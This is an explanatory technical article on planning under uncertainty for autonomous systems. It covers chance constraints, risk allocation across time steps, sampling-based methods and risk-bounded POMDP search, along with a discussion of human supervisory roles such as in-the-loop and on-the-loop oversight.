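# Planning under uncertainty for autonomous systems: limits on risk and the role of human supervisors

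## What does it mean to plan with a limit on the probability of failure?

Planning under uncertainty is the part of robotics and control engineering that deals with machines whose actions may not turn out as intended. A gust may push a delivery drone sideways, a spacecraft's thruster may fire slightly too hard, or a pedestrian may step off the kerb in front of a car. The planner, the software that works out the machine's actions in advance, has to allow for such possibilities. In one method, which began in operations research in the 1950s and reached robotics decades later, the user sets a limit on the probability of failure, such as one collision in a thousand trips. The planner then searches for the most efficient plan that stays under that limit, which engineers call a chance constraint. The limit is almost never zero, and the model used to calculate the probabilities may leave things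 out, which raises the question of what a human supervisor should do about the remaining risk.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a small cleaning robot drives along a wall. It picks up more dust the closer it runs to the wall, but it must not touch the wall. The plan covers ten time steps, and this length is called the horizon. The state is whatever the planner needs to predict what comes next. Here it is a single number, yₜ, the robot's distance from the wall at step t, though a real vehicle's state usually includes its velocity as well. The control, uₜ, is the planned sideways movement at step t. The constraint is that yₜ stays above zero. The planner minimizes the cost, which is the sum of the ten planned distances, because the robot leaves more dust behind when it is farther from the wall.

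With perfect wheels and sensors the best plan would run a hair's breadth from the wall. Suppose instead that the wheels slip a little at random, so that

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + uₜ + wₜ

where the slip wₜ follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Suppose also that the sensors put the robot 20 cm from the wall at the start, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The planner then has no single state to work from, only a probability distribution over states, and that distribution is the belief state. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them on the way, their variances add up to 9 + 4t after t steps. The standard deviation grows from 3 cm at the start to 5 cm after four steps and 7 cm after ten.

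Ignoring this spread when planning is dangerous, and good optimisation increases the danger, because the optimal path tends to run right up to a constraint. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) simulated a vehicle on a route past several obstacles. The planner had no model of uncertainty, and its route left no margin around the obstacles. When they added random disturbances, the vehicle had a 94.1% probability of hitting an obstacle.

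### Worst case, penalty or limit

The most cautious remedy is to plan for the worst case. Suppose the slip never exceeds 6 cm in one step and the starting error never exceeds 9 cm, where each limit is three standard deviations. If every error is towards the wall, the robot is 69 cm closer than planned at the tenth step, so the plan has to keep it 69 cm away at that step. Very little dust lies that far from the wall, but a planned distance of 21 cm is enough to reduce the chance of contact at that step to about 0.13%.

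The 6 cm bound was also a simplification, because a Gaussian distribution has no largest value. At 35 cm the chance of contact is about three in ten million, and no distance makes it zero. Ono and colleagues say zero risk is often impossible for real vehicles for the same reason, since a disturbance big enough to push the vehicle out of its safe region nearly always has a probability above zero. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, therefore describe a chance constraint as a compromise, because requiring a condition to hold for every possible value of the uncertain data could be "too costly or even impossible". Where errors have a small physical bound, worst-case planning sacrifices little performance and gives a stronger guarantee, but errors from wind and wheel slip seldom have such a bound.

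Another remedy is to penalise failure. The planner adds a penalty, c, for every step at which the robot touches the wall, and minimises the expected total of dust and penalties.

The chance constraint leaves the price out and fixes the probability:

Pr(y₁ > 0 and y₂ > 0 and … and y₁₀ > 0) ≥ 1 − Δ

Here Δ is the risk limit, the largest probability of failure that the user allows. With Δ = 0.01, the robot must have at least a 99% probability of completing the whole drive without contact. Because the formula covers all ten steps together, it is a joint chance constraint. A separate limit of 1% at each step would be much weaker, since the ten risks could add up to almost 10% over the drive. The planner divides the total risk among the steps, which is called risk allocation. The limit applies per drive, so a robot that makes the same drive a hundred times a day and uses its full allowance each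 time will touch the wall about once a day.

One plan can have several limits on the probability of failure. In the running example from the paper by Ono and colleagues, a small passenger aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, stopping over in a scenic area for five to ten time units. The passengers accept a 1% chance of missing one of these goals, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

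The approach originated outside robotics. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) proposed it for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example; Nemirovski and Shapiro also credit a paper that Charnes and Cooper wrote with Symonds. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) then gave conditions under which such a problem can be rewritten without random quantities. This matters in practice because the formula above is hard to work with. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that simulation is sometimes the only way to check whether a plan satisfies it, and that simulation takes a lot of computation when Δ is small. Using the formula also requires knowing the probability distribution.

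### Why a penalty is not a limit

Ono and colleagues tested whether a penalty for failure could serve the same purpose as a limit on its probability. Raising the penalty makes a plan safer, so a high enough penalty should make it safe enough. Their simulated vehicle had to cross a square, one unit on a side, from corner to corner in ten time steps, with a square obstacle 0.6 units on a side in the area. The planner minimised the expected sum of the squared speed at each step plus a penalty c for each step inside the obstacle. They ran it with penalties of 1, 10 and 100, using 100 random obstacle positions for each.

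| Charge c | Mean path length | Lowest failure probability | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1.57 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.12 |

A path of length 1.41 is the straight diagonal. With a charge of 1, the planner sent the vehicle through the obstacle every time, because a detour added more to the objective than a collision did. In the middle row, the same charge of 10 produced a failure probability of about one in ten for one position of the obstacle and a certain collision for another. The planner goes straight through whenever a detour would add more to the objective than the expected charge, and how much a detour adds depends on where the obstacle sits. Even a charge of 100 left a 12% chance of failure in the worst layout.

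So a user who picks a penalty for failure does not know in advance what probability of failure will result. On the same kind of layout, Ono and colleagues' chance-constrained planner, with a limit of 1%, produced failure probabilities that averaged 0.96% and hardly varied. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the second used a more detailed model of the vehicle's motion.

The comparison understates a little how well penalties can work. It used three penalties, each ten times the last, and applied each one to every layout. Tuning the penalty to each layout would give better results, and some planners do roughly this by calculation. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, explains that standard step-by-step optimisation could not handle the probability of failing at any point in a drive, because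 that probability does not add up step by step as fuel use does. According to a Tech Briefs summary of work by Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA, the solution is to replace the probability with an expected number of failures, then use a multiplier to add that number to the quantity being minimised. The multiplier is again a penalty for failure, but it is derived from a limit that the user sets.

Sometimes the plain penalty is the better choice. Ono and colleagues recommend it when the user cares mainly about the cost of failure and less about its probability. If the cleaning robot has a rubber bumper and each touch does two euros' worth of damage to the paint, the penalty should be two euros. A hard limit of 1% would make little sense there, because it could force the robot to leave half the dust behind just to lower the probability of a touch from 1.1% to 0.9%. Under a limit, there is also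 no benefit to being safer than required, so the optimal plan normally uses up the whole of Δ. And a limit treats a scratch and a wreck the same, unlike measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes. Limits make most sense where failure is grave and hard to assign a penalty, and where someone has to be able to say beforehand how likely it is.

### Where a person comes in

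A user who sets a limit of 1% accepts a plan with up to a 1% probability of failure, and that probability accounts only for what is in the model. The cleaning robot's model includes wheel slip and sensor error, but not a toy on the floor or a map that misplaces the wall by 10 cm. Something else has to deal with the failures that the limit allows and the ones that nobody modelled. That could be a person or a softer bumper, which is often cheaper.

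Engineers and lawyers describe the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, and quotes the definitions that Human Rights Watch drew up for weapons in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The cleaning robot's caretaker is in the loop if they must press "go" before each drive, on the loop if they watch the drive, ready to press the stop button, and out of the loop if they have gone home.

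DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop these terms, partly because which one applies depends on which process one counts as the loop. For example, a driver who steers and switches on adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only keeping the distance to the car ahead.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, accept that the label depends on the process but think the distinction between in the loop and on the loop is worth keeping. They ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If no output would follow, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the system would carry on but the person could stop or change it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A machine that acts once somebody approves and a machine that allows a few seconds for a veto can look close together on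 a scale of automation, but only the second acts if nobody responds. The test has to be applied to each decision separately. Their example is a car that needs confirmation for every lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route, but can do nothing about the braking as it happens.

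Baum and Laux argue that the gate, where a person must approve every output, may supply no oversight at all. That person is a working part of the process, and if they approve out of habit, the process runs as it would have without them, only slower. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt the same view in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, their study of university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this happens to people who use AI agents, who stop looking closely at what they permit after enough requests for permission. Baum and Laux's claim is partly a matter of definition, since they reserve the word "oversight" for a person who is prepared and able to step in from outside the process. They do allow that one person can hold both roles. A caretaker who looks at the floor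 before pressing "go", and sometimes refuses, is doing something useful, but how often people manage that has to be measured in experiments.

Baum and Laux also recognise a kind of control that takes place before the machine acts. Someone who sets the trigger distance for emergency braking, and revises it after seeing how the car behaves, is on the loop in their sense, even though nobody could intervene during the braking. Choosing the risk limit Δ fits that description well. A user can supervise the robot without watching it drive by setting Δ at 1%, counting the scuff marks at the end of the month and then lowering Δ to 0.5%.

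On public roads, a person at a distance may either drive a vehicle or assist it. *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021) gives an explanation of the difference from Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard terms. A driverless car finds a double-parked vehicle blocking its lane and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line, so it signals a person in an operations centre. If that person steers the car round using a joystick and the car's cameras, this is remote driving. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, describes such requests as a response to circumstances the system is not designed to handle, in which the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. If the car cannot go on without an answer,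 that one manoeuvre needs the adviser's approval, but the car still does all of the driving.

The British standards body, BSI, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving slightly differently. BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as information or advice from beyond line of sight, excluding any immediate safety-critical intervention. Its definition of remote driving includes steering, braking and accelerating, but also monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". An earlier version, from 2022, required the remote driver to perform the driving task in real time. Under the 2023 wording, a person in an operations centre who watches one car, ready to brake if something goes wrong, counts as driving it even if they never touch the controls.

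## How does a planner compute a plan that respects the limit?

A joint chance constraint is hard to compute with because it limits a single probability that covers many events. To check a plan for the cleaning robot exactly, a computer would have to integrate a ten-dimensional bell curve over all the cases in which the robot stays clear of the wall at every step, and no formula gives that integral. The standard method, which Ono and colleagues use, avoids this problem by assuming that the motion is linear (the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, plus noise) and that the noise is Gaussian. The planner can then convert each probability into a distance, move the walls inwards by that distance and plan a route as if there were no noise.

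### From a bell curve to a safety margin

The planner first works out how far the machine may stray from its planned path. The cleaning robot's position is a single number, with a variance of 9 + 4t after t steps. A vehicle whose state includes position and velocity has a covariance matrix Σₜ instead, which holds the variance of each quantity and the degree to which their errors go together. If the vehicle moves according to

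xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

and the disturbance wₜ has covariance W, then

Σₜ₊₁ = A Σₜ Aᵀ + W

The second equation does not contain the control uₜ, so steering differently moves the centre of the bell curve without changing its width. The planner can therefore calculate every width before it chooses a path.

Next comes the margin. Suppose the robot may touch the wall at step t with a probability of at most δₜ. Its real distance from the wall follows a bell curve around the planned distance ȳₜ, with standard deviation σₜ, so the condition holds exactly when

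ȳₜ ≥ z(δₜ) σₜ

Here z(δ) is the number of standard deviations from the mean beyond which one tail of the curve holds a probability of δ. It is 2.33 for 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 3.72 for 0.01%. The right-hand side is the safety margin. For a slanting wall, the planner uses the standard deviation at right angles to the wall. Cutting the risk a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, makes the margin just 60% larger, but only if the tails are Gaussian.

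So far nothing corrects the robot's errors on the way. Most machines do correct them, and Ono and colleagues build this into the plan by adding a feedback term to the control:

uₜ = ūₜ + K(xₜ − x̄ₜ)

The planner chooses ūₜ in advance, and the term with K pushes the machine back towards its planned state x̄ₜ. The covariance then evolves under A + BK instead of A, and with a suitable K it stops growing. If the cleaning robot could measure its distance exactly and corrected half of its error at each step, its standard deviation would settle at 2.3 cm instead of reaching 7 cm at the tenth step. The margin for a 0.1% risk at that step would fall from 22 cm to 7 cm. Some problems have no solution without such feedback. In *Optimal Covariance Control for Stochastic Systems Under Chance Constraints* (2018), a test vehicle with a risk limit of 0.05% on each constraint had no acceptable path until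 the controller limited the spread of its possible states, which otherwise outgrew the available space.

With feedback, the command computed after a large error may exceed what the motors can deliver, and from then on the distribution is no longer Gaussian. Ono and colleagues treat this as another kind of failure and set aside part of the risk limit for the chance that a motor reaches its maximum.

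### Dividing the limit among the steps

The margin formula handles one step at a time, whereas the user's 1% applies to the whole drive. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). So if each step gets a share δₜ of the risk, and the shares add up to no more than Δ, any plan that satisfies the separate limits also satisfies the joint one.

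The shares in the inequality don't have to be equal. Suppose a warehouse cart drives for ten steps with a limit of 1%, and its controller holds its standard deviation at 0.1 m throughout. An equal split gives each step 0.1% and a margin of 0.31 m. For nine of the steps the cart is in a wide aisle, a metre from anything, but at the sixth it has to squeeze round a crate. The planner can cut the nine aisle shares to 0.01% each, which widens their margins to 0.37 m without affecting the route, and give the remaining 0.91% to the step at the crate. The margin there shrinks to 0.24 m, so the cart can pass 7 cm closer to the crate. If a painted line on the other side left room for a margin of only 0.28 m, the equal split would produce no plan, but the uneven one would still work.

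In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) introduced risk allocation with the example of a racing driver who passes close to the wall at the corner to save time but stays well away from it on the straight, where passing close would save none.

The gain from an uneven split depends on the steps being different. The original cleaning robot, without feedback, leaves more dust for every centimetre it keeps from the wall at any step. Its ten planned distances add up to 168.8 cm with equal shares and about 168.5 cm with the best split, a reduction that is hardly worth the effort.

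The split also affects how often the machine fails. In a small control problem, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) divides the same nominal risk budget over the horizon in several ways. When later steps got larger shares, the controller could apply an average input of 0.349 but broke the true limit with a probability of 1.74%. Giving the larger shares to earlier steps reduced the average input to 0.237 and the probability to 0.25%.

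How much of the budget goes unused depends partly on how the failures overlap. Boole's inequality is exact when no two failures can happen on the same drive, as with two obstacles so far apart that a vehicle could hit only one of them. It is nearly exact when failures are rare and independent. Ten independent risks of 0.1% combine to 0.9955%, while the inequality gives 1%. The most budget goes unused when the failures always happen together. If a cart has a 0.1% risk at each of ten steps, and failing at one means failing at all ten, the true probability of failure is 0.1%. Adding the risks counts the same accident ten times, which leaves nine tenths of a 1% limit unused.

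Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to lie nearer the favourable end. The cleaning robot without feedback is a counterexample. Its errors at the ninth and tenth steps have a correlation of 0.96, so a robot that has drifted into the wall at one step is probably still there at the next. Feedback weakens this correlation. Splitting the risk unevenly between steps also reduces double counting, because when one step has nearly all the risk, there is little left to count twice.

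An older, far more conservative technique drew an ellipsoid around the planned states, large enough to contain the required probability, and kept the whole ellipsoid clear of every boundary. In *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control*, Vitus and Tomlin put the conservatism of the ellipsoid at 72.9% and that of Boole's inequality at 0.7% on a problem with two states and two constraints.

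### Finding the best split

The cart's split was easy to see. For a real route, Ono and Williams proposed a procedure called iterative risk allocation, which starts by giving each step an equal share of the allowed risk and plans a path with the resulting margins. At some steps the path touches the edge of the margin, so the margin constrains it. At the others the path stays clear of the edge, and the real risk is below the step's share. The procedure takes back part of the unused risk from those steps, divides it equally among the steps where the path touches the edge, and plans again. It stops when the plan no longer improves by a worthwhile amount.

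With the setting that Ono and Williams used in their tests, each round removes 70% of the unused part of a step's share. The shares of the cart's nine idle steps fall from 0.1% to 0.03% in the first round and to 0.009% in the second, which leaves 0.92% for the step at the crate. Two rounds are enough to reach roughly the split given above. No round can make the plan worse, because the procedure loosens only the margins that were constraining the path and tightens only those that had room. The procedure may still stop before it reaches the best possible split.

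In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to stay as low as possible over the floor of Monterey Bay, modeled with real depth data, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom in 20 steps. The ellipsoid method kept the vehicle an average of 99.3 m above the floor, with a failure probability below 0.001%. Iterative risk allocation lowered the average to 55.2 m, with a failure probability of 3.7%. It took 4.1 seconds to compute instead of 1.9, a small delay compared with the benefit to a survey vehicle, whose images improve as it gets closer to the floor.

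For linear motion and Gaussian noise, the planner can also choose the path and the split together. Ono and colleagues prove that this combined problem is convex if the limit is no more than 50% and the objective function is convex. In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable plans is acceptable, and a plan that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Standard software can therefore find the best plan quickly by improving it step by step. The problem is no longer convex if the planner must also choose the feedback, because the margin is then the product of two unknowns, the spread and the factor z(δ). Vitus and Tomlin alternate between finding the best feedback for a fixed split and the best split for fixed feedback, but this method isn't guaranteed to find the best pair.

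### Obstacles

So far, the robot has had to stay on one side of each boundary. But it can pass a pillar in the middle of a room on either the left or the right. The route halfway between those two goes through the pillar, so the problem is no longer convex. A search that only improves on its current path can then settle on the left-hand route even when the right-hand one is shorter.

Ono and colleagues handle a rectangular obstacle by choosing one of its four sides for each time step and requiring the vehicle to be beyond that side with the necessary probability. With these choices made, the planner can treat the obstacle as a single wall at each step and apply the methods above. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since one rectangle and ten steps give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, separate problems.

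Branch and bound avoids solving most of these combinations. The planner fixes a side of the obstacle for the first step, ignores the obstacle at all later steps, and finds the lowest-cost plan. Adding the missing requirements cannot lower the cost, so no complete plan with that first choice can cost less. If this cost is higher than that of the best complete plan found so far, the planner drops the whole branch, which may contain hundreds of thousands of combinations. Otherwise it fixes a side for the second step and repeats the process.

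Computing these lower bounds also takes time, because the margins depend on the split. Ono and colleagues found that the planner can save time by giving every step the entire limit Δ when computing a bound. The resulting plan is too risky to use, since the shares add up to ten times the limit, but its cost is still a valid lower bound. Giving every step the same fixed limit also fixes the margins, so if the cost is linear too, each bound needs only a linear programme, which is easy to solve. The planner works out the proper split only at the ends of the branches that survive.

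The complete system, the p-Sulu Planner, adds an outer search for a schedule, including when to reach each goal and how long to stay there. In one simulation, a vehicle had to cross a room either through a narrow gap between an obstacle and the wall or by a detour round the other side. With a risk limit of 10%, the planner chose the gap, at a cost of 1.21. At 1% it chose the detour, at 3.64, and at 0.1% a slightly wider detour, at 3.84. Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% tripled the cost, while tightening it further to 0.1% added only about 5%, so users would benefit from trying several limits before choosing one.

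The constraints apply only at the time steps, which leaves a gap in the guarantee that is unrelated to probability. In another of the simulations, the straight line between two safe positions appears to cross an obstacle. Ono and colleagues point to a known remedy, tightening the constraints a little further.

### Planning with samples

A planner can also avoid the margin formula by drawing random examples of what might happen. In particle control, a method that Lars Blackmore published in 2006, the computer draws perhaps a hundred complete sequences of disturbances, called particles. It then looks for the controls that best meet the planner's objective while letting no more than the permitted fraction of particles end in failure. This treats the joint constraint directly, without Boole's inequality, and works for any distribution that the computer can sample. But the planner has to choose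 which particles may fail, which adds a yes-or-no decision to the search for each one. A finite number of particles also can't guarantee that the plan meets the limit. In the underwater test, Ono and Williams could use only 20 particles. The plan for a 100-second dive took 481 seconds to compute, and its failure probability was 8.5% against a limit of 5%.

The scenario approach is stricter: the plan must succeed in every sample. That removes the yes-or-no choices, and it allows a guarantee. A theorem that Marco Campi and Simone Garatti published in 2008 implies the following for convex problems. If the plan has d adjustable numbers and succeeds in N independent samples, its true failure probability is at most Δ, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

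N ≥ (2/Δ) (ln(1/β) + d)

The confidence is needed because the samples might be unusually mild by chance. For the warehouse cart, with ten adjustable movements, a limit of 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of such samples, N is 4,764.

The theorem works because at most d of the samples determine the plan. The planner could delete any of the others without changing the result, so a new sample is unlikely to be one that would have changed it. The same argument shows that the method is cautious, because it puts the cart's average failure probability at no more than 10/4,765, or about 0.2%, which is a fifth of what the user allowed. A very small limit requires many more samples. The one-in-a-million limit on entering a storm, from the passenger flight described earlier, would need about 48 million, even with only ten adjustable numbers.

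As *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes, the scenario approach does not need Boole's inequality either, because each sample is a whole trajectory, but existing versions cover only a finite number of steps. The theorem also requires convexity, so it does not apply directly to a room with a pillar.

### How the methods compare

Ono and colleagues tested the main alternatives on the same kind of square crossing as in their penalty test, with 100 random layouts and a limit of 1%. They simulated each plan a million times to measure how often it failed. The cost in the table measures control effort.

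| Method | Mean failure probability | Mean cost | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised split, with feedback | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Optimised split, no feedback | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Equal split | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Particle control, 100 particles | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

In the optimised plans, Boole's inequality left very little of the risk limit unused. The equal split left almost all of it unused, mostly because the vehicle is near the obstacle at only a few steps and the unused shares from other steps cannot be moved to those few. Its plans had costs about 9% higher than the optimised ones with feedback, and their costs were higher in all 100 layouts.

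The equal-split plans were also far quicker to compute. According to the article's text, the optimised split takes about twice as long as the equal one, but the measured times differ much more. The equal split took 0.42 seconds, while the optimised split took 25.0 seconds without feedback (60 times as long) and 54.8 seconds with it (130 times as long). The factor of two fits the difference between the two optimised versions. An operator who plans a flight the evening before can spare a minute to save 9% of the effort. For a vehicle that has to replan every second, the equal split is the only method in the table that is fast enough, and its plans are safer than the user asked for.

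Particle control has the lowest cost only because its plans exceed the risk limit, on average by a factor of twelve. The optimiser fits the path closely around the hundred particles it has, so the path can fail under a disturbance that is not among them. The scenario theorem does not cover obstacles, but it suggests that such failures should be expected. A plan with about 20 adjustable numbers that succeeded in all 100 samples could still fail as often as one time in five on average. More particles would help, but with 300 a single layout took 4,596 seconds, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

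### Air taxis, and the cost of more obstacles

The p-Sulu Planner's most realistic test on a full mission with obstacles was a set of three simulated sightseeing flights from Provincetown to Bedford. Each had three no-fly zones and a flying time of 13 to 15 minutes. Wind pushed the aircraft off course with a standard deviation of 100 m in each one-minute step. The planner could accept up to a 10% risk of missing the right runways, a 10% risk of missing the scenic areas and a 0.01% risk of entering a no-fly zone.

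| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of entering a no-fly zone, planner that ignores noise | 37.3% | 22.7% | 37.2% |
| The same, p-Sulu | 0.0027% | 0.0026% | 0.0028% |
| Cost, planner that ignores noise | 24.2 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Cost, p-Sulu | 27.5 | 23.7 | 22.3 |
| Computing time, p-Sulu | 60 s | 390 s | 198 s |

The p-Sulu plans had a cost 11.5% to 13.6% higher than the simpler planner's, but their risk of entering a no-fly zone was about ten thousand times lower. They also kept the other two risks below 10%, whereas the simpler planner missed a runway almost every time. The no-fly risk was only about a quarter of its limit, probably in part because the method counts crossing the line along the chosen side of a zone as a failure, even where that line extends past the corner into open sky.

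The computing times are acceptable before take-off, when Ono and colleagues intended the planner to be used, but too long for a pilotless aircraft that has to get round a moving storm. In a separate set of 20 runs with up to three obstacles and up to four waypoints, the time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles but stayed in the same order of magnitude when waypoints were added. Each obstacle multiplies the number of possible routes, while a waypoint adds one more condition that the path must meet. These runs had far fewer obstacles than a car park, which has hundreds.

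### Making it faster

The simplest way to save time is to go back to the equal split, which engineers still use. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) describes it as the standard approximation. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) also divides one part of its risk budget equally over the steps. This adds caution, but the problem has fewer variables and stays convex. Other planners keep adjusting the shares while the machine is running, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

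Equal shares still leave the planner to choose which side of each obstacle to pass. Several planners therefore cover the free floor space with overlapping convex regions that contain no obstacles, and plan a path from one region to the next. Within a region, there is no obstacle to go around, so the planner doesn't have to choose a side. *Optimal Stochastic Vehicle Path Planning Using Covariance Steering* (2018) leaves the choice of regions to the optimiser, so some yes-or-no decisions remain. *PRISM* (2026) steers both the planned path and its spread through a given sequence of safe regions, using the same Gaussian margins as before.

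Strawser and Williams (2022), in *Motion Planning Under Uncertainty with Complex Agents and Environments via Hybrid Search*, went further in separating the two decisions. Their search first finds a promising order of regions, looking only at the obstacles that matter for getting from start to goal, and then optimises a path through them within the risk limit. It stops at the first plan that works. On maps of up to 100 obstacles, it was much faster than a program that, like p-Sulu, chooses a side for every obstacle at every step. That program has to include every obstacle, though most are nowhere near the route.

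Strawser and Williams also compared their search with the chance-constrained random tree, which Luders, Kothari and How proposed in 2010. An ordinary random tree grows routes outwards from the start. The computer picks a random point, extends the nearest branch towards it and keeps the new piece if it hits nothing. The chance-constrained version keeps the piece only if its risk of collision is also within the limit. The trees are quick because they don't search for the best route. On five simulated missions for an underwater glider at Kolumbo, a submerged volcano near Greece, a basic tree found a first plan in between 11 milliseconds and about a second. Strawser and Williams' search took between 55 and 556 milliseconds. The tree's first plans scored 2 to 55 times as high on the measure being minimised, often because they went far off course, although Strawser and Williams point out that more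 time would have improved them.

They also made sampling more practical by replacing the yes-or-no choice for each sample with a smooth curve that rises from zero to one as a simulated vehicle moves into an obstacle. An ordinary optimiser can then reduce the curve's average value across the samples. A graphics processor can simulate all the samples in parallel, which cut the computing time from 182 seconds to 24 for a simple car model with 3,732 samples. Particle control had taken over an hour with only 300 samples, though on a different problem and older hardware. Even 24 seconds is too slow for driving in traffic.

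When the obstacles are people, the trees also have to account for movement. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tree-based planners that estimate the risk of each branch from a forecast of where everyone will be. One of them, by Chiang and colleagues, tolerates more risk the further ahead a step is. Forecasts of a crowd become vague within seconds, so under a strict limit at every step the planner would soon be unable to extend the tree. Allowing more risk at later steps is another form of risk allocation, and it makes sense for a robot that will replan before reaching them.

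## Does the limit still hold when the system observes and replans?

A fixed plan keeps the same path whatever the sensors detect, even if it uses feedback to steer the machine back to that path. A policy gives an action for every situation the system may face, so a cart that sees an obstruction can take another route.

Suppose a warehouse cart comes to a blind corner, and there is a 10% chance that a pallet blocks the aisle beyond it. The cart can turn the corner, and will collide if the pallet is there, or it can take a long detour. If the limit on collision risk is 1%, a fixed plan has to take the detour every time. Now suppose the cart has a camera that spots a pallet nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. The cart looks first, takes the detour if the camera shows a pallet, and otherwise turns. It collides only if there is a pallet and the camera misses it, which has a probability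 of 10% × 10%, or 1%. This policy meets the limit, and the cart goes the short way 91% of the time.

### Adding up risk over a tree of observations

The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has sets of states, actions and observations, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the sensors then report. It also has a reward for each action, a starting belief state and a horizon. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) addresses the chance-constrained version, which adds a set of failure states and a risk limit Δ. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) defines this version so that a system in a failure state can take no further action. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of failure is at most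 Δ.

The probability of failure from the present belief onwards is the execution risk. It follows a recursion:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ p(o) er(bₒ)

Here r(b) is the probability, under belief b, that the system is in a failure state now. If it has not failed, the policy's next action leads to observation o with probability p(o), and bₒ is the belief after that observation. At the horizon, only the r(b) term remains. The factor 1 − r(b) makes each failure count once, since a cart that has crashed cannot crash again.

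At the blind corner, the camera has a 9% chance of showing a pallet, and the detour that follows has no risk. It has a 91% chance of showing a clear aisle, and turning then has a 1.1% risk because one in 91 of those clear views is wrong. The weighted average risk is 1%. If the drive up to the corner has its own 0.2% risk, the total is 0.2% + 0.998 × 1%, or about 1.2%, so the policy exceeds the limit.

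The recursion averages over observations, so a plan can meet the safety limit on average and still be very unsafe after some observations. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, give the example of three equally likely observations after which the probability of being safe is 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the plan meets a 70% safety requirement, even though the robot has a 90% chance of being unsafe after one of the three observations. They prefer to set a minimum probability of safety for each belief and limit the share of observation sequences that fall below it.

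Santana and colleagues say they partly address this problem by applying the limit again from every belief at which the mission continues. This removes some bad branches but also some good policies. After a clear view, the cart at the corner faces a risk of 1.1%, so a planner that applies the 1% limit there rules out the turn, even though the whole policy has a risk of exactly 1%.

### Pruning the tree

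With three actions and four observations, a tree ten steps deep has 12¹⁰ branches, about 62 billion. The risk limit adds a separate difficulty, because Khonji, Jasour and Williams prove that planning under it is NP-hard even when the plan has only two steps and the system can observe its state perfectly. Nobody knows a fast exact method for NP-hard problems. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with items of different value and weight. Each branch of a policy resembles an item, with its reward as the value and its risk as the weight. Whether a risk is acceptable on one branch therefore depends on how much risk the others carry.

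Santana and colleagues' search algorithm, RAO\*, explores the tree piece by piece. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) describes how it starts from the current belief and adds the possible actions, the observations that may follow and the resulting beliefs. RAO\* uses an estimate of future reward to choose where to look next, and an estimate of future risk, which must never be higher than the true risk, to decide what to discard.

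Suppose the limit is 1% and an action has two equally likely outcomes. The first has an immediate risk of 1.5%, which contributes 0.75% to the total, so the second can have a risk of at most 0.5%. If the second outcome's immediate risk is 0.8%, the search can drop the action without looking further ahead. If it is 0.3%, the total so far is 0.9% and the search keeps the action, but later steps may still push the total over the limit.

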